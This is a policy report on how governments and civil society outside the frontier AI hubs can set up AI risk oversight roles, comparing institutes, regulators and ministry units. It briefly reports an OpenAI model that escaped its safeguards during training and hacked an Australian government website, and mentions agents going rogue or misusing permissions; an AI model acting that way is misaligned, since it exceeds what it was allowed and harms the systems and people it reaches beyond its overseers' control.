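# Building AI risk oversight roles in governments and civil society outside the frontier AI hubs

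## What AI risk oversight means in a country without frontier developers

AI risk oversight is the ongoing work of finding out what harm artificial intelligence systems do or could do, and of acting, advising or reporting on it. Governments began to create dedicated bodies for this work in 2023, starting with the United Kingdom and the United States, which are both home to developers of advanced AI. Most countries have no such developers. Their ministries, banks and hospitals, as well as their criminals, use systems that a few foreign companies build and control. People who oversee those systems from these countries know less about them than the developers do and have little say in what the developers build.

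### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic launched in June 2026, was a frontier model on its release. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 issued a declaration describing frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (reproduced in Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*). Because the definition is relative, a model can leave the category without changing when newer models overtake it, so a law that uses the term needs its own threshold.

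A *frontier developer* is a company or laboratory that trains frontier models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. A *frontier AI hub* is a country where such developers are based, mainly the United States and China.

An *oversight role* is a post, unit or body with a standing duty to identify AI risks and to act, advise or report on them. It can be a single official or a larger unit, such as Britain's National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) go rogue. The British government set aside £40 million for the unit in October 2026, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). A *mandate* is the law, decree, charter or board decision that gives a role its duties, powers and resources. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, empowers the European Commission's AI Office to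 enforce rules on the developers of general-purpose models.

AI safety institutes and AI regulators are easy to confuse. An *AI safety institute* (AISI) is a state-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI, usually without power to enforce rules. Canada's, which opened in November 2024 with C$50 million, does research under the federal industry ministry. An *AI regulator* is a public authority that can enforce legal duties on those who develop, supply or use AI. The clearest example is the EU's AI Office, which can request information from model providers and apply sanctions, as *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains. The difference matters most when a company refuses to cooperate, because an institute can then only persuade. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, says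 institutes "will only guide regulation, not make it". The same think tank argued that the AI Office is not really an institute, although it represents the EU among them.

### Why such a country is still exposed

A country without an AI industry is still exposed to AI risks. Developers sell access to their models over the internet, and much of the software that attackers probe for weaknesses is used worldwide.

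Public services that rely on foreign models are exposed to decisions made abroad about those models. For example, Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats, is to receive up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

Access of this kind can stop overnight. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled both models for every user, LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported, and said it had received no specific details of the security concern behind the order. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States,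 including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's statement in NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a member of the House of Lords complaining four days later that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act, which would have left a hospital or tax office abroad that had built a service on either model with no more warning than that.

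AI can also expose countries without frontier developers to cyberattacks. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language on which a great many sites run, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. Organisations were exposed because they used PHP, whether or not anyone in their country had ever trained a model. Agents can also cross borders by themselves. In September 2026, it emerged that an OpenAI model had slipped its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website.

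### What it can do, and what it cannot

A government with no frontier developers in its country still has the ordinary powers of a state over its territory, budget and foreign relations, and several of these powers are relevant to AI.

The most direct way for a country without frontier developers to influence them is to control access to its market. It can set conditions for selling a model on its territory, as the EU does with American developers. How much influence this gives depends on the size of the market. A developer will accept a lot of paperwork to keep the EU's customers, but it may stay out of a small country that sets demanding conditions on its own.

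A government can write conditions into its own procurement contracts without passing a new law. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey recommend that the United Kingdom record the risk of losing access to frontier AI in its procurement terms and on its national risk registers. They also advise running frontier AI on local infrastructure to protect against what they call a "foreign kill switch". They start from the premise that competing head-to-head with the United States and China is all but impossible for Britain. It would be even harder for almost every other country.

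Sector regulators can oversee the organisations that use AI. A banking supervisor or medical devices agency already has authority over a bank or hospital that uses a model, wherever the model comes from. Digital Watch summarises a general argument for this approach that Oliver Ilott made in 2024 as director of the British institute. He argued that AI risks depend so heavily on context that no single institution could handle them all, and one that tried would duplicate the government. The weakness of this approach is that a regulator that can tell a hospital to stop using a model has no authority over the laboratory that trained it.

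Governments can also harden critical infrastructure, such as power grids, telecoms and the state's own networks, without asking developers to change anything. Two British pilot projects found more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But the projects used frontier AI to find them, so even this work depends on frontier developers.

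Criminal law applies to people who use AI for fraud, intrusion or more serious crimes. The UK's AI Security Institute formed a team in 2025 to research AI-related crime, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Prosecution is much harder when the offender is abroad, and harder still when an AI agent caused the damage without anyone instructing it to.

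The remaining option is diplomacy, and Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate guarantees of access with one another. States with less to bargain with can work through the United Nations. Its Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 researchers created by a resolution of all 193 member states, released its first assessment on 1 July 2026. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) explains that the Panel builds the evidence and that a Global Dialogue, with its first session in Geneva that month, turns the evidence into direction for policymakers. A seat there lets a country express its views but does not give it access to a model to test.

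None of these levers gives a government control over training or assured *pre-release access*, meaning permission to test a model before its developer makes it generally available. The developer decides what a model learns, which safeguards it gets and when the work should pause, and only the developer's own government might be able to overrule those decisions directly. Without pre-release access, a government may first be able to examine a model on the same day as people who intend to misuse it.

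### Why Britain serves as the comparison

The United Kingdom is a borderline hub. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London but belongs to an American company, and the models that the British institute most wants to test come largely from firms under American jurisdiction. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. It began with £100 million, when its American counterpart had $10 million for the year. HM Treasury announced another £120 million for it in October 2026.

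For a while this gave the institute a great deal of access. According to Hansard, a minister told the Lords in June 2026 that it had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reported that the Trump administration later that year asked developers to withhold new models from the institute, then dropped the request in October. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that month that testing of the latest generation was under way. When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

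Britain's experience is useful elsewhere mainly as an upper bound on the access other countries can expect. Britain has the richest institute and close ties to Washington, yet the institute can still lose early access for reasons outside its control. A country with a tenth of the money should not design a role that works only with such access.

### How the institute model spread

Britain launched its AI safety institute around the Bletchley summit of November 2023, and the United States announced one the same month. Japan, Singapore and Canada followed, some by creating new organisations and others, like Singapore, by giving the job to an existing research centre. At a second summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, leaders declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" (UK government, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, 2024).

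The institutes launched that network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as its first chair. Its mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Government of Canada, 2024), describes the members as technical organisations and sets four priorities: research, testing (including joint exercises), shared guidance on matters such as how to interpret tests, and inclusion. Inclusion, the priority of most interest to governments outside the group, means sharing information and technical tools with countries at all levels of development.

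The Network has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. Some accounts give eleven, probably because eleven parties signed the Seoul Statement, including Germany and Italy but not Kenya. *AI Safety Institutes*, written between the Statement and the Network's launch, therefore counts ten countries and the EU. By the launch, Kenya had joined but Germany and Italy had not, so CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists nine countries and the EU. China, the second major AI hub, is not a member.

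The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members confirmed the name at a meeting in San Diego in the first week of December 2025, and the UK government announced it on 9 December in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. (MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dates the British institute's own statement to 8 December.) The network kept the same ten members, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The membership was still the same when the group met in Seoul in 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). By then, the members had completed their first best-practice document, a guide to model testing for evaluators outside government.

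In February 2025, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A government that founds a "safety institute" today is therefore using a name that the first institute has dropped, and it will find its counterparts under other names.

### The main kinds of role

An institute is only one way to organise oversight, and it is not obviously the best one for a country that cannot count on early access. The table lists the main alternatives. A country can have several at once, and the EU's AI Office combines two.

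| Kind of role | What it can do | What it cannot do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | Test models, study risks, advise government, work with counterparts abroad | Usually cannot compel a developer to give access or change a model | Canada's AI safety institute |
| Regulator | Demand information, set conditions, impose sanctions | Cannot go beyond its statute; struggles to enforce against a firm with no local presence | The EU's AI Office |
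| Unit in a ministry or elsewhere in central government | Brief ministers quickly, coordinate departments, lead the response to an incident | Cannot easily criticise its own minister; needs separate legal powers to bind companies | Britain's planned National Agentic Security Unit |
| Parliamentary or audit function | Question ministers in public, check how government spends on AI and uses it | Cannot run daily oversight; seldom has the skills to test a model | The House of Lords exchange of June 2026 |
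| Civil society monitor | Compare, publish and criticise governments and companies alike | Cannot compel answers or see confidential material | Centre for Future Generations |

A monitor, the role in the last row, has the fewest powers but can still find things out. The Centre for Future Generations used desk research and interviews for its 2024 comparison. It found that the EU's AI Office had gone more than 104 days since its launch without hiring a head for its AI safety unit or a chief scientist, while the American institute had found its head of AI safety within 74 days. But it could list the funding for the French and Japanese institutes only as "unclear". A body with an information power, a legal right to demand documents, data or answers, could have insisted on the figures.

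## Deciding which risks the role should cover and whether it is worth the cost

A government that copies another country's institution usually copies its scope too. Britain's institute concentrates on frontier models and leaves bias aside, which may suit a government that often gets early access to those models. A government without that access, whose welfare ministry already uses an algorithm to rank families, could found the same institute and leave its largest problem unaddressed. The first task, before choosing an institution, is therefore to list where AI can harm the country, find out who already deals with each risk, and identify the risks nobody covers.

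### Taking stock of exposure

For each risk, the inventory should record which people, services or networks an AI system could harm, which body already deals with that harm, and what risk remains after that body has done all it can. Officials tend to overstate existing coverage because almost any ministry can point to a strategy that mentions AI. A stricter test is to ask the body what case it last handled and what it required someone to do.

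*Misuse* means that people use AI to do harm, above all through cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud. Most countries already have a body in charge of each, such as a computer emergency team, a public health institute or a police fraud unit, but it is unclear whether these bodies can cope with attackers who have AI. The emergency team can list the software that hospitals and power companies run and check how long they took to install the last urgent fix. Banks know how many customers lost money to scams that used cloned voices. Biological risk is harder to measure because it has to be assessed before an attack happens, but a government can find out whether anyone checks orders for synthetic DNA and how fast a laboratory could identify an unfamiliar pathogen. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025), which reports on a discussion of a proposed African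 agenda for AI safety, says that weak cybersecurity, data literacy and governance leave vulnerable people highly susceptible to AI harms. Figures by country are scarce, so a government will mostly have to collect its own.

*Autonomous systems* can cause damage that nobody ordered, as when the OpenAI model hacked the Australian website and there was no criminal to arrest. An emergency team can fix the vulnerability, but it may not know whom to call at the developer to stop the agent. AI agents run from abroad can reach any system exposed to the internet, and a ministry's own agents can misuse the permissions that staff gave them. The inventory should list every agent that a public body runs, what it can change without a person's approval, and who can switch it off.

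*AI systems in daily use* score welfare claims and loan applications, direct police patrols and alert hospital staff about patients. The harm usually comes from ordinary errors repeated thousands of times. Ministries often do not know which systems they run, so purchase records and budget lines are a better starting point than a questionnaire. A data protection authority may check how a system handles personal data, and a banking supervisor may look at credit scoring, but often nobody checks whether the predictions are right or which people they are wrong about.

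*Dependence* is the broadest group. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describe how small states get locked in by relying on foreign suppliers for models, cloud services and chips, lacking domestic investment, and taking their rules from outside templates. Cai and Guan recommend systems that are "usable, maintainable, and exitable", the last meaning that the contract and data formats let the buyer change supplier. An oversight role can test this by asking each public service how long it would keep working if its AI supplier cut it off. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends concentrating on critical and regulated sectors, such as health care and telecommunications, where control matters more than cost. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues more broadly for "sovereign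 AI" strategies, which would let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in its own interest. Much of that is industrial policy, and an oversight role that takes it on may end up promoting the industry it should oversee.

### Whether to aim at the developers

Many of these harms begin in a foreign laboratory, so a government may want its oversight role to change what the laboratory does. *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, a January 2026 essay by Anton Leicht, argues against this. Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. By middle powers he means, loosely, countries with some international influence that do not develop frontier AI. He thinks that people who worry about AI risk have tried to use these countries to shape American AI development, and that this does not work.

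His main example is the EU's AI Act, the most serious attempt so far to bind foreign developers through domestic law. The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement. The Act's Code of Practice turns its duties for general-purpose models into concrete steps, and Leicht concedes that the Code's safety chapter is an effective tool. But he doubts that the EU could enforce the chapter once it became a real burden, because a developer could ask the US administration to intervene. He is also unsure that the Act secures much more transparency than California's SB-53 would have produced anyway.

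He has even less hope for treaties. The United Nations cannot act against the wishes of a major power, and he sees no way that a US government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. He considers only one plan honest about what success would take. It comes from two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, and would have middle powers threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. Any country in such a coalition would benefit from deserting it, so he thinks it would be impossible to persuade countries to adopt the plan.

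He also thinks the timing is bad for rules that reach across borders, because they work best when mid-level officials settle them before politicians take notice, and presidents now take notice of AI. He thinks the EU's data protection law succeeded partly because officials settled it before politicians noticed.

Leicht adds that the attempts do damage. In the United States, opponents can dismiss safety rules as European imports. At home, safety advocates appear to use their country's scarce bargaining power for a global mission, so ministers stop listening to them on subjects where they could help. He wants them to work instead on defences against misuse, because criminals will see rich populations with unprepared governments as easy targets, and on protection against economic loss, because a middle power can do little to tax and redistribute the revenue when American AI companies displace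 its workers. He also wants them to help write national AI strategies. Leicht and Ball (2026) put this more positively in *The Race Worth Winning*, arguing that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

The essay rests more on political judgement than on data, but for small countries it looks sound. If the EU struggles to bind American developers, a country of ten million will not manage it alone. The argument is weaker for countries that make something the developers need. Forethought, for instance, discusses a deal in which middle powers keep supplying chips and the United States keeps giving them frontier AI. Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, though he calls using it to halt AI development economically suicidal.

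He sounded more favourable to outside influence in an interview that Tom Reed recorded for 80,000 Hours on 19 June 2026. Asked about losing control of AI systems, he said that decisions improve when more countries have a say, including the ability to withdraw computing power or supplies, because a single volatile actor can do something very stupid. This is somewhat at odds with the essay, although the essay did allow that middle powers might have influence if they first became strong. Whichever view is right, a country without chip plants or large data centres has nothing to withdraw.

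Anthonio Oladimeji, who deploys AI in health care in Nigeria and wrote *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*, thinks Leicht is largely correct about countries like Canada and Britain, which have working institutions and can choose between strategies. Nigeria has almost no one in the meetings where others write the rules, so its first problem is getting into them. He also rejects the choice between national interest and global risk, because an official who understands misuse and failures of oversight can both protect Nigerians and contribute usefully to international negotiations. In his experience, talk of existential risk does not persuade Nigerian officials, but arguments about economic sovereignty do so immediately. This is one person's testimony, but it could help anyone who has to persuade a finance ministry to fund a new role.

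Cai and Guan give some support to the point about capacity. They write that getting developing countries onto a list of signatories is easy, and that real inclusion means those countries can evaluate models and regulate procurement themselves.

Campaigners for a treaty against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) argue that countries without frontier AI developers can help by having their leaders say openly that advanced AI could kill everyone. This would make a treaty easier to propose and harder to dismiss, they say. Such a country gives up little by being the first to endorse a treaty. Summit hosts can also influence the international agenda. Japan used its G7 presidency in 2023 to start work on common rules for advanced AI, while France turned the 2025 Paris summit away from safety. Leicht responds that Washington will not accept limits from abroad,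 and that no one has made much progress in persuading smaller governments to make preventing extinction their main national priority.

Neither side can cite a tested case, but a public statement costs far less than a testing laboratory. It therefore seems enough for whoever holds the role to brief the head of government on extreme risks once or twice a year. The head of government then decides what to say in public.

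### Frontier models or systems already in use

Even when a role covers only harm inside the country, whoever sets it up has to decide how much attention frontier models deserve. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that the new AI safety institutes watch frontier models by design and leave harm from deployed systems in the Global South unassessed. By Global South they mean Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* similarly distinguishes model risks, which come from an AI system's capabilities, from deployment risks, which come from how institutions and societies use it. Many of the harms in Africa are deployment risks.

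Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted the published audits of deployed systems in these regions over ten years, excluding self-audits. They found fewer than twenty, and between ten and fifteen on the strictest definition. By comparison, earlier research they cite documented 234 algorithms in the public sector of Latin America alone. The rest of their evidence comes from six projects by their own organisation, Eticas, whose business is auditing algorithms.

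The most detailed of these concerns a model that a Latin American government used to find children at risk. It drew on 280 variables about 3.9 million children and suggested alerts for the top 5 percent. Its reported accuracy measure was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. But the model actually predicted whether the state would separate a child from its family, which happens to about 3 children in 1,000. At the alert threshold, it caught 73 percent of those cases. Among 100,000 children, it would raise 5,000 alerts and still miss about 80 of the 300 separations. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, whom its developers had left out of the training data. Eticas delivered the audit in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

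In Brazil, Eticas audited Robot Laura, software that warns hospital staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. In 2,874 records from one hospital, its positive predictions for patients aged 18 to 39 were right 68 percent of the time for men and 39 percent of the time for women. In Buenos Aires, court-appointed experts found in 2022 that police had used a face recognition system meant for finding fugitives to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list.

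These cases are strong evidence that audits find real faults. The evidence that audits are rare is weaker, because the paper describes no search procedure. Its authors also have an interest in that conclusion, which they disclose. Eticas sells such audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. Even so, the conclusion would change only if they had missed a great many audits.

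Some of the paper's claims about the institutes do not hold up. It gives their average budget as $10 million without citing a source. That matches the American institute's budget for one year, but the British and Canadian institutes began with several times as much. The known sums may also cover different numbers of years, so they do not yield a meaningful average. The paper also describes the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, as the International Network's first report, although the paper's reference list gives Britain's science and technology department as the publisher. The review's omissions are therefore weak evidence about the Network.

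These errors don't change the main point. Britain's refusal to work on bias is consistent with it, and testing a frontier model in a laboratory will not reveal that a welfare office is scoring children its own model was not trained on. Reviews of deployed systems can also reveal the other kinds of risk. When Eticas assessed a service that gives farming advice in Kenya and India, it found no structured defence against prompt injection (text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions) and no plan for AI incidents.

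### When a separate role costs too much

Assigning officials to review AI systems takes them away from other work. If only a few dozen people in a country can read a technical evaluation, most of them already work for the cyber team, the central bank or the medicines regulator, and a new AI office would hire them away. The same country may have hospitals without enough nurses and courts that are years behind. A minister can reasonably put those needs ahead of an AI risk that may never materialise. A government that creates the office anyway, mainly for appearances, is likely to get one that exists in name only.

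Cai and Guan come close to making this objection. They argue that the states with the least capacity need cheap capacity building more than expensive rules copied from elsewhere, which may go unenforced or burden young local firms. In the readiness ranking they use, Fiji comes 108th and Cambodia 118th. Costa Rica and Uruguay are better placed and have clear national strategies, which they wrote with outside help, yet Cai and Guan judge that neither can do intensive technical regulation on its own.

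Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the real shortage is money for evaluation, and that skilled people will appear once somebody pays for the work. They point to thirteen light assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, in which small teams found fixable problems in every system. A German development agency supported that work, though, and they do not say what it cost. Their stronger evidence is Brazil's national AI plan, which commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, with less than half of one percent for oversight and governance. A government that spends on that scale can afford some oversight, but cost is a much more serious objection in a country that is buying its first few systems.

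Instead of creating a new office, a government can give an existing body part-time responsibility for AI risk oversight. This is the better choice when the uncovered risks are few, are close to the body's current work, and would take less than one full-time post to cover. It also makes sense when the body already has powers that a new office might wait years for, such as a banking supervisor's right to inspect. It is a bad choice when the body runs the systems it would have to check, as a welfare ministry does. A more common problem is that urgent work takes up the time meant for oversight. A government can guard against this by naming the official responsible, setting the days they spend on the work, and asking for one written assessment a year, so that a missing assessment makes it clear that the work has stopped.

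### A worked example

Torvia is an invented country of ten million people with no frontier developer. Its officials score six risks from 0 to 5 on exposure, existing cover and the state's ability to act. They calculate priority as exposure × (5 − cover) × ability, so the maximum is 125. They multiply the scores because a risk the state cannot affect, or that another body fully covers, should get zero however frightening it is.

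| Risk | Exposure | Existing cover | Ability to act | Priority | Main reason for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in welfare and hospital systems | 4 | 1 | 5 | 80 | The state buys the systems; nobody checks their accuracy |
| Sudden loss of foreign models | 4 | 1 | 3 | 48 | Tax and health services use them; few have a fallback |
| Agents acting without authorisation | 3 | 0 | 3 | 45 | No body has the duty |
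| AI-assisted cyberattack | 5 | 3 | 4 | 40 | The emergency team is competent but small |
| AI-assisted fraud | 4 | 3 | 3 | 24 | Police and the banking supervisor share the work |
| Biological misuse | 3 | 2 | 2 | 18 | The health institute watches for outbreaks; nobody checks DNA orders |

The scores are guesses, so the officials test what happens when any one of them moves by a point. Welfare and hospital errors stay first in every test. Their priority never falls below 60, and no other risk rises above 64. A one-point change can reorder the next three risks. For example, if the emergency team deserves a 2 for cover instead of a 3, cyberattack rises from 40 to 60 and moves into second place. Torvia therefore ignores the small gaps between those three and looks at who covers them. Cyberattack stays with the emergency team, and the new role takes on welfare and hospital systems, the loss of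 foreign models, and unauthorised agents.

Fraud stays where it is. Biological misuse has the lowest priority, but the formula underrates it, because a rare event that could kill thousands gets the same 3 for exposure as a frequent nuisance. The officials therefore add a rule that any risk of mass death must have a named owner, whatever its priority. They assign biological misuse to the health institute and ask the new role to brief the institute every year.

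They then estimate the work, again with invented figures. Reviewing four welfare or hospital systems a year at 60 working days each takes 240 days. Handling reports about agents takes 60 days, keeping a list of services that rely on foreign models takes 40, and briefings take 40. The total is 380 days, or two full-time posts at 190 working days a year, which justifies a small unit in Torvia but not an institute. If the data protection authority agreed to review the welfare and hospital systems, the remaining 140 days would be less than one post, and a part-time duty in the emergency team would be enough.

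## Choosing where in government to place the role

Torvia has enough work for two posts, and almost any part of its government could house them. The host institution determines who can overrule the staff, what they earn, whether they can demand documents from a hospital, and how easily the next minister can abolish the posts. Governments have so far used seven institutional forms. The ratings in the table are judgements based on a few young institutions, and a strong or weak director could make any of them wrong.

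| Form | Speed of creation | Independence | Hiring specialists | Legal powers | Survival of a change of government | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in a ministry | Weeks or months | Low | Poor on civil service pay | Only the minister's | Low | Canada |
| Technical institute | Months | Medium | Good with its own pay scale | Usually none | Medium; its purpose may change | Britain, Germany |
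| Institute at a university or research body | Months | Medium | Good | None | Medium; better if a law names it | Singapore, South Korea, India |
| New duties for an existing regulator | Months; longer if the law must change | As high as the regulator's own | Medium | Strong | High | Germany's Bundesnetzagentur |
| Separate statutory agency | Years | Medium to high | Medium | Strong | High | Spain |
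| Body under the security services | Months | Low | Medium; staff need clearance | Strong against attackers, weak elsewhere | High | France, in part |
| State company | Months to two years | Low to medium | Good if exempt from public pay rules | None without a statute | Medium | Malaysia |

### The first institutes and what followed

Most governments that have copied an existing model have chosen the technical institute. Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest studied the British, American and Japanese institutes in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They found that all three were technical government bodies with a clear duty to work on the safety of advanced AI, but no regulatory powers. The institutes' work centred on safety evaluations, supported by their core functions of research, standards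 and cooperation. The study also reported criticism that the institutes specialised too narrowly and might duplicate the work of existing bodies.

Two of the three have since changed direction. Britain's institute passed from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024 and dropped "safety" from its name seven months later. The Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and gave more weight to national security, innovation and competitiveness, as Wählisch notes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026). Both institutes still operate. These cases are thin evidence, but they suggest that a new government is more likely to redirect an institute than to abolish it, so founders who care about a particular risk should try to get responsibility for it written into law.

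Several newer institutes also have looser structures than the first three. France's combines four existing organisations without creating a new legal entity, according to Wählisch, and Germany's began with two. This reduces duplication, because the experts stay in the bodies that a new institute might have competed with, and it brings the institutes closer to regulators.

### Building on existing authorities

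Germany's National Security Council, which is chaired by the chancellor (Bundesregierung, *Germany gets a National Security Council*), approved an AI safety and security institute on 8 June 2026. The institute started work in Berlin 12 weeks later, on 31 August. It could start so fast because it does not yet have its own legal form. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a "virtual" institution that draws on two existing authorities. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers cybersecurity, meaning attacks on AI systems and their misuse. The Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates networks such as telecoms and energy, covers unintended faults, such as a medical system that misses a tumour (dpa-AFX, *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*).

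This division is hard to apply to AI agents. When an agent breaks into a company's network without being instructed to, the incident is both an accident for its developer and an attack on the company. dpa-AFX points out that the line between the two kinds of safety is not always clear. Any government that divides the work this way should decide in advance which authority handles such cases.

A quick start also did not give Germany much testing capacity. mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung* reported that in late October the BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had not tested the model itself.

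The Bundesnetzagentur has a second AI role, as a regulator under the EU's AI Act. It coordinates supervision across Germany and oversees types of product that previously had no supervisor. The financial supervisor and the states' media authorities keep their own sectors so that companies can deal with officials they already know, as the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) explains. An existing regulator has inspectors, lawyers and an appeals procedure, and a new government can hardly abolish it without disrupting the industries it supervises. But the regulator has to divide its attention between AI and its other work.

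The two German roles may conflict. The institute has no regulatory powers and relies on developers to share information voluntarily. Pralle and colleagues warn that developers may withhold information if they think the Bundesnetzagentur could use it to ask the European Commission to act against them. They suggest that the institute give its two hosts only general findings that do not identify a developer. Industry associations also want the two roles clearly separated, though some of their own members would be regulated.

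Some evidence supports this worry. Britain's institute, which cannot compel anyone, tested Mythos before its release. The EU can compel developers, but in June 2026 there was no official word that its attempts to get models for cybersecurity testing had succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. Britain's money and its ties to Washington could explain the difference just as well. But a country that won't get access to new models before release has little confidential cooperation to lose. It probably gains more from a host that can require hospitals and banks to answer questions.

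Germany has not settled the institute's permanent form. Pralle and colleagues make a case for a limited company owned by the federal government, like SPRIND, the state agency that funds high-risk innovation. The law governing SPRIND lets it pay staff more than comparable federal employees when there are compelling reasons, and carry over 30 percent of its annual federal funding to the next year. The government would still appoint the institute's director, and could issue instructions and demand information. The institute would have SPRIND's freedoms over pay and funding only if parliament granted them.

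German interest groups disagree about where an AI security institute belongs. *AI Security Institute* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry association Bitkom, favours the digital ministry and wants one of the ministries involved to have a clear lead. The TÜV-Verband, the association of technical inspection companies, wants a standalone institution that brings in independent testers, which could mean work for its members.

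France's institute is closer to the security services, because the prime minister's defence and national security secretariat helps steer it. A security body can work with classified information about attackers, and a new government is likely to keep it. The drawbacks are secrecy and a narrow focus on threats from outside. Such a body is also badly placed to examine how the police use AI. In Buenos Aires, it took court-appointed experts to reveal what the police had done with face recognition.

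### Universities and research bodies

Singapore gave the task to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2024. The centre already had researchers and a director, so the government did not have to set up a new organisation. A university can hire specialists on academic terms and is used to publishing results. But it cannot demand information from a company, and it may hesitate to criticise the agencies that fund it.

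Singapore also keeps some technical work inside government. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency for the digital and media industries, developed Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for finding risks in language models (IMDA, *Redefining AI safety*, 2026). The university institute runs workshops and red-teaming challenges (organised attempts to make a model misbehave) with partners in the region (Singapore AISI, *About us*). This arrangement suits a government that wants to learn about models and help companies test them, but it would not help Torvia inspect its welfare ministry.

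South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. Within a week the president declared martial law, and by the following June a president from the opposing party had taken office, but the institute survived. The AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, probably helped because it expressly provides for an AI safety institute. The science ministry enforces the Act, which took effect in January 2026, so the laboratory can supply expertise without having to decide on penalties.

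India's government announced a distributed institute in January 2025. Its hub is in the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme under the electronics and information technology ministry, and its spokes are universities and other partners. National guidelines from November 2025 give the institute a technical role in testing and standards, while a separate group coordinates policy between ministries. The spokes can work on problems that a frontier testing laboratory might ignore, such as deepfake detection or bias in Indian languages. But each partner may finish its own project while nobody combines the results or responds to an emergency. A distributed institute therefore needs a hub with its own technical staff and someone who can set priorities.

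Canada combines a small office in its industry ministry with outside research. CIFAR, a research organisation, runs projects that scientists propose, and the National Research Council leads those that the government requests. A ministry can set up an office like this by moving staff and money, and can usually close it the same way. The office has ready access to its minister but cannot easily contradict them in public. The outside researchers partly make up for the shortage of specialists and can keep their expertise if the ministry loses interest.

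### A separate agency or a state company

Spain has the clearest example of an agency created to supervise AI. A budget law authorised the agency, AESIA, in December 2021, and the government approved its statute in August 2023. AESIA began work in A Coruña in June 2024, about two and a half years after the budget law. Much of its authority comes from the EU's AI Act and Spanish rules that apply it. A country outside the EU would have to write the agency's duties itself as well as set up the agency. Kenya's proposed AI commissioner would be another separate office of this kind.

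That long process has some advantages. A minister cannot simply reassign an agency's staff, and the agency can build up enforcement experience that a temporary unit would lose. Spain's agency still belongs to the digital ministry's portfolio, so its separate legal status doesn't make it fully independent of government. An agency also needs a head, lawyers, and finance and personnel staff before anyone reviews an AI system. A state as large as Spain can afford them, but two specialists in Torvia would spend much of their time running their own office.

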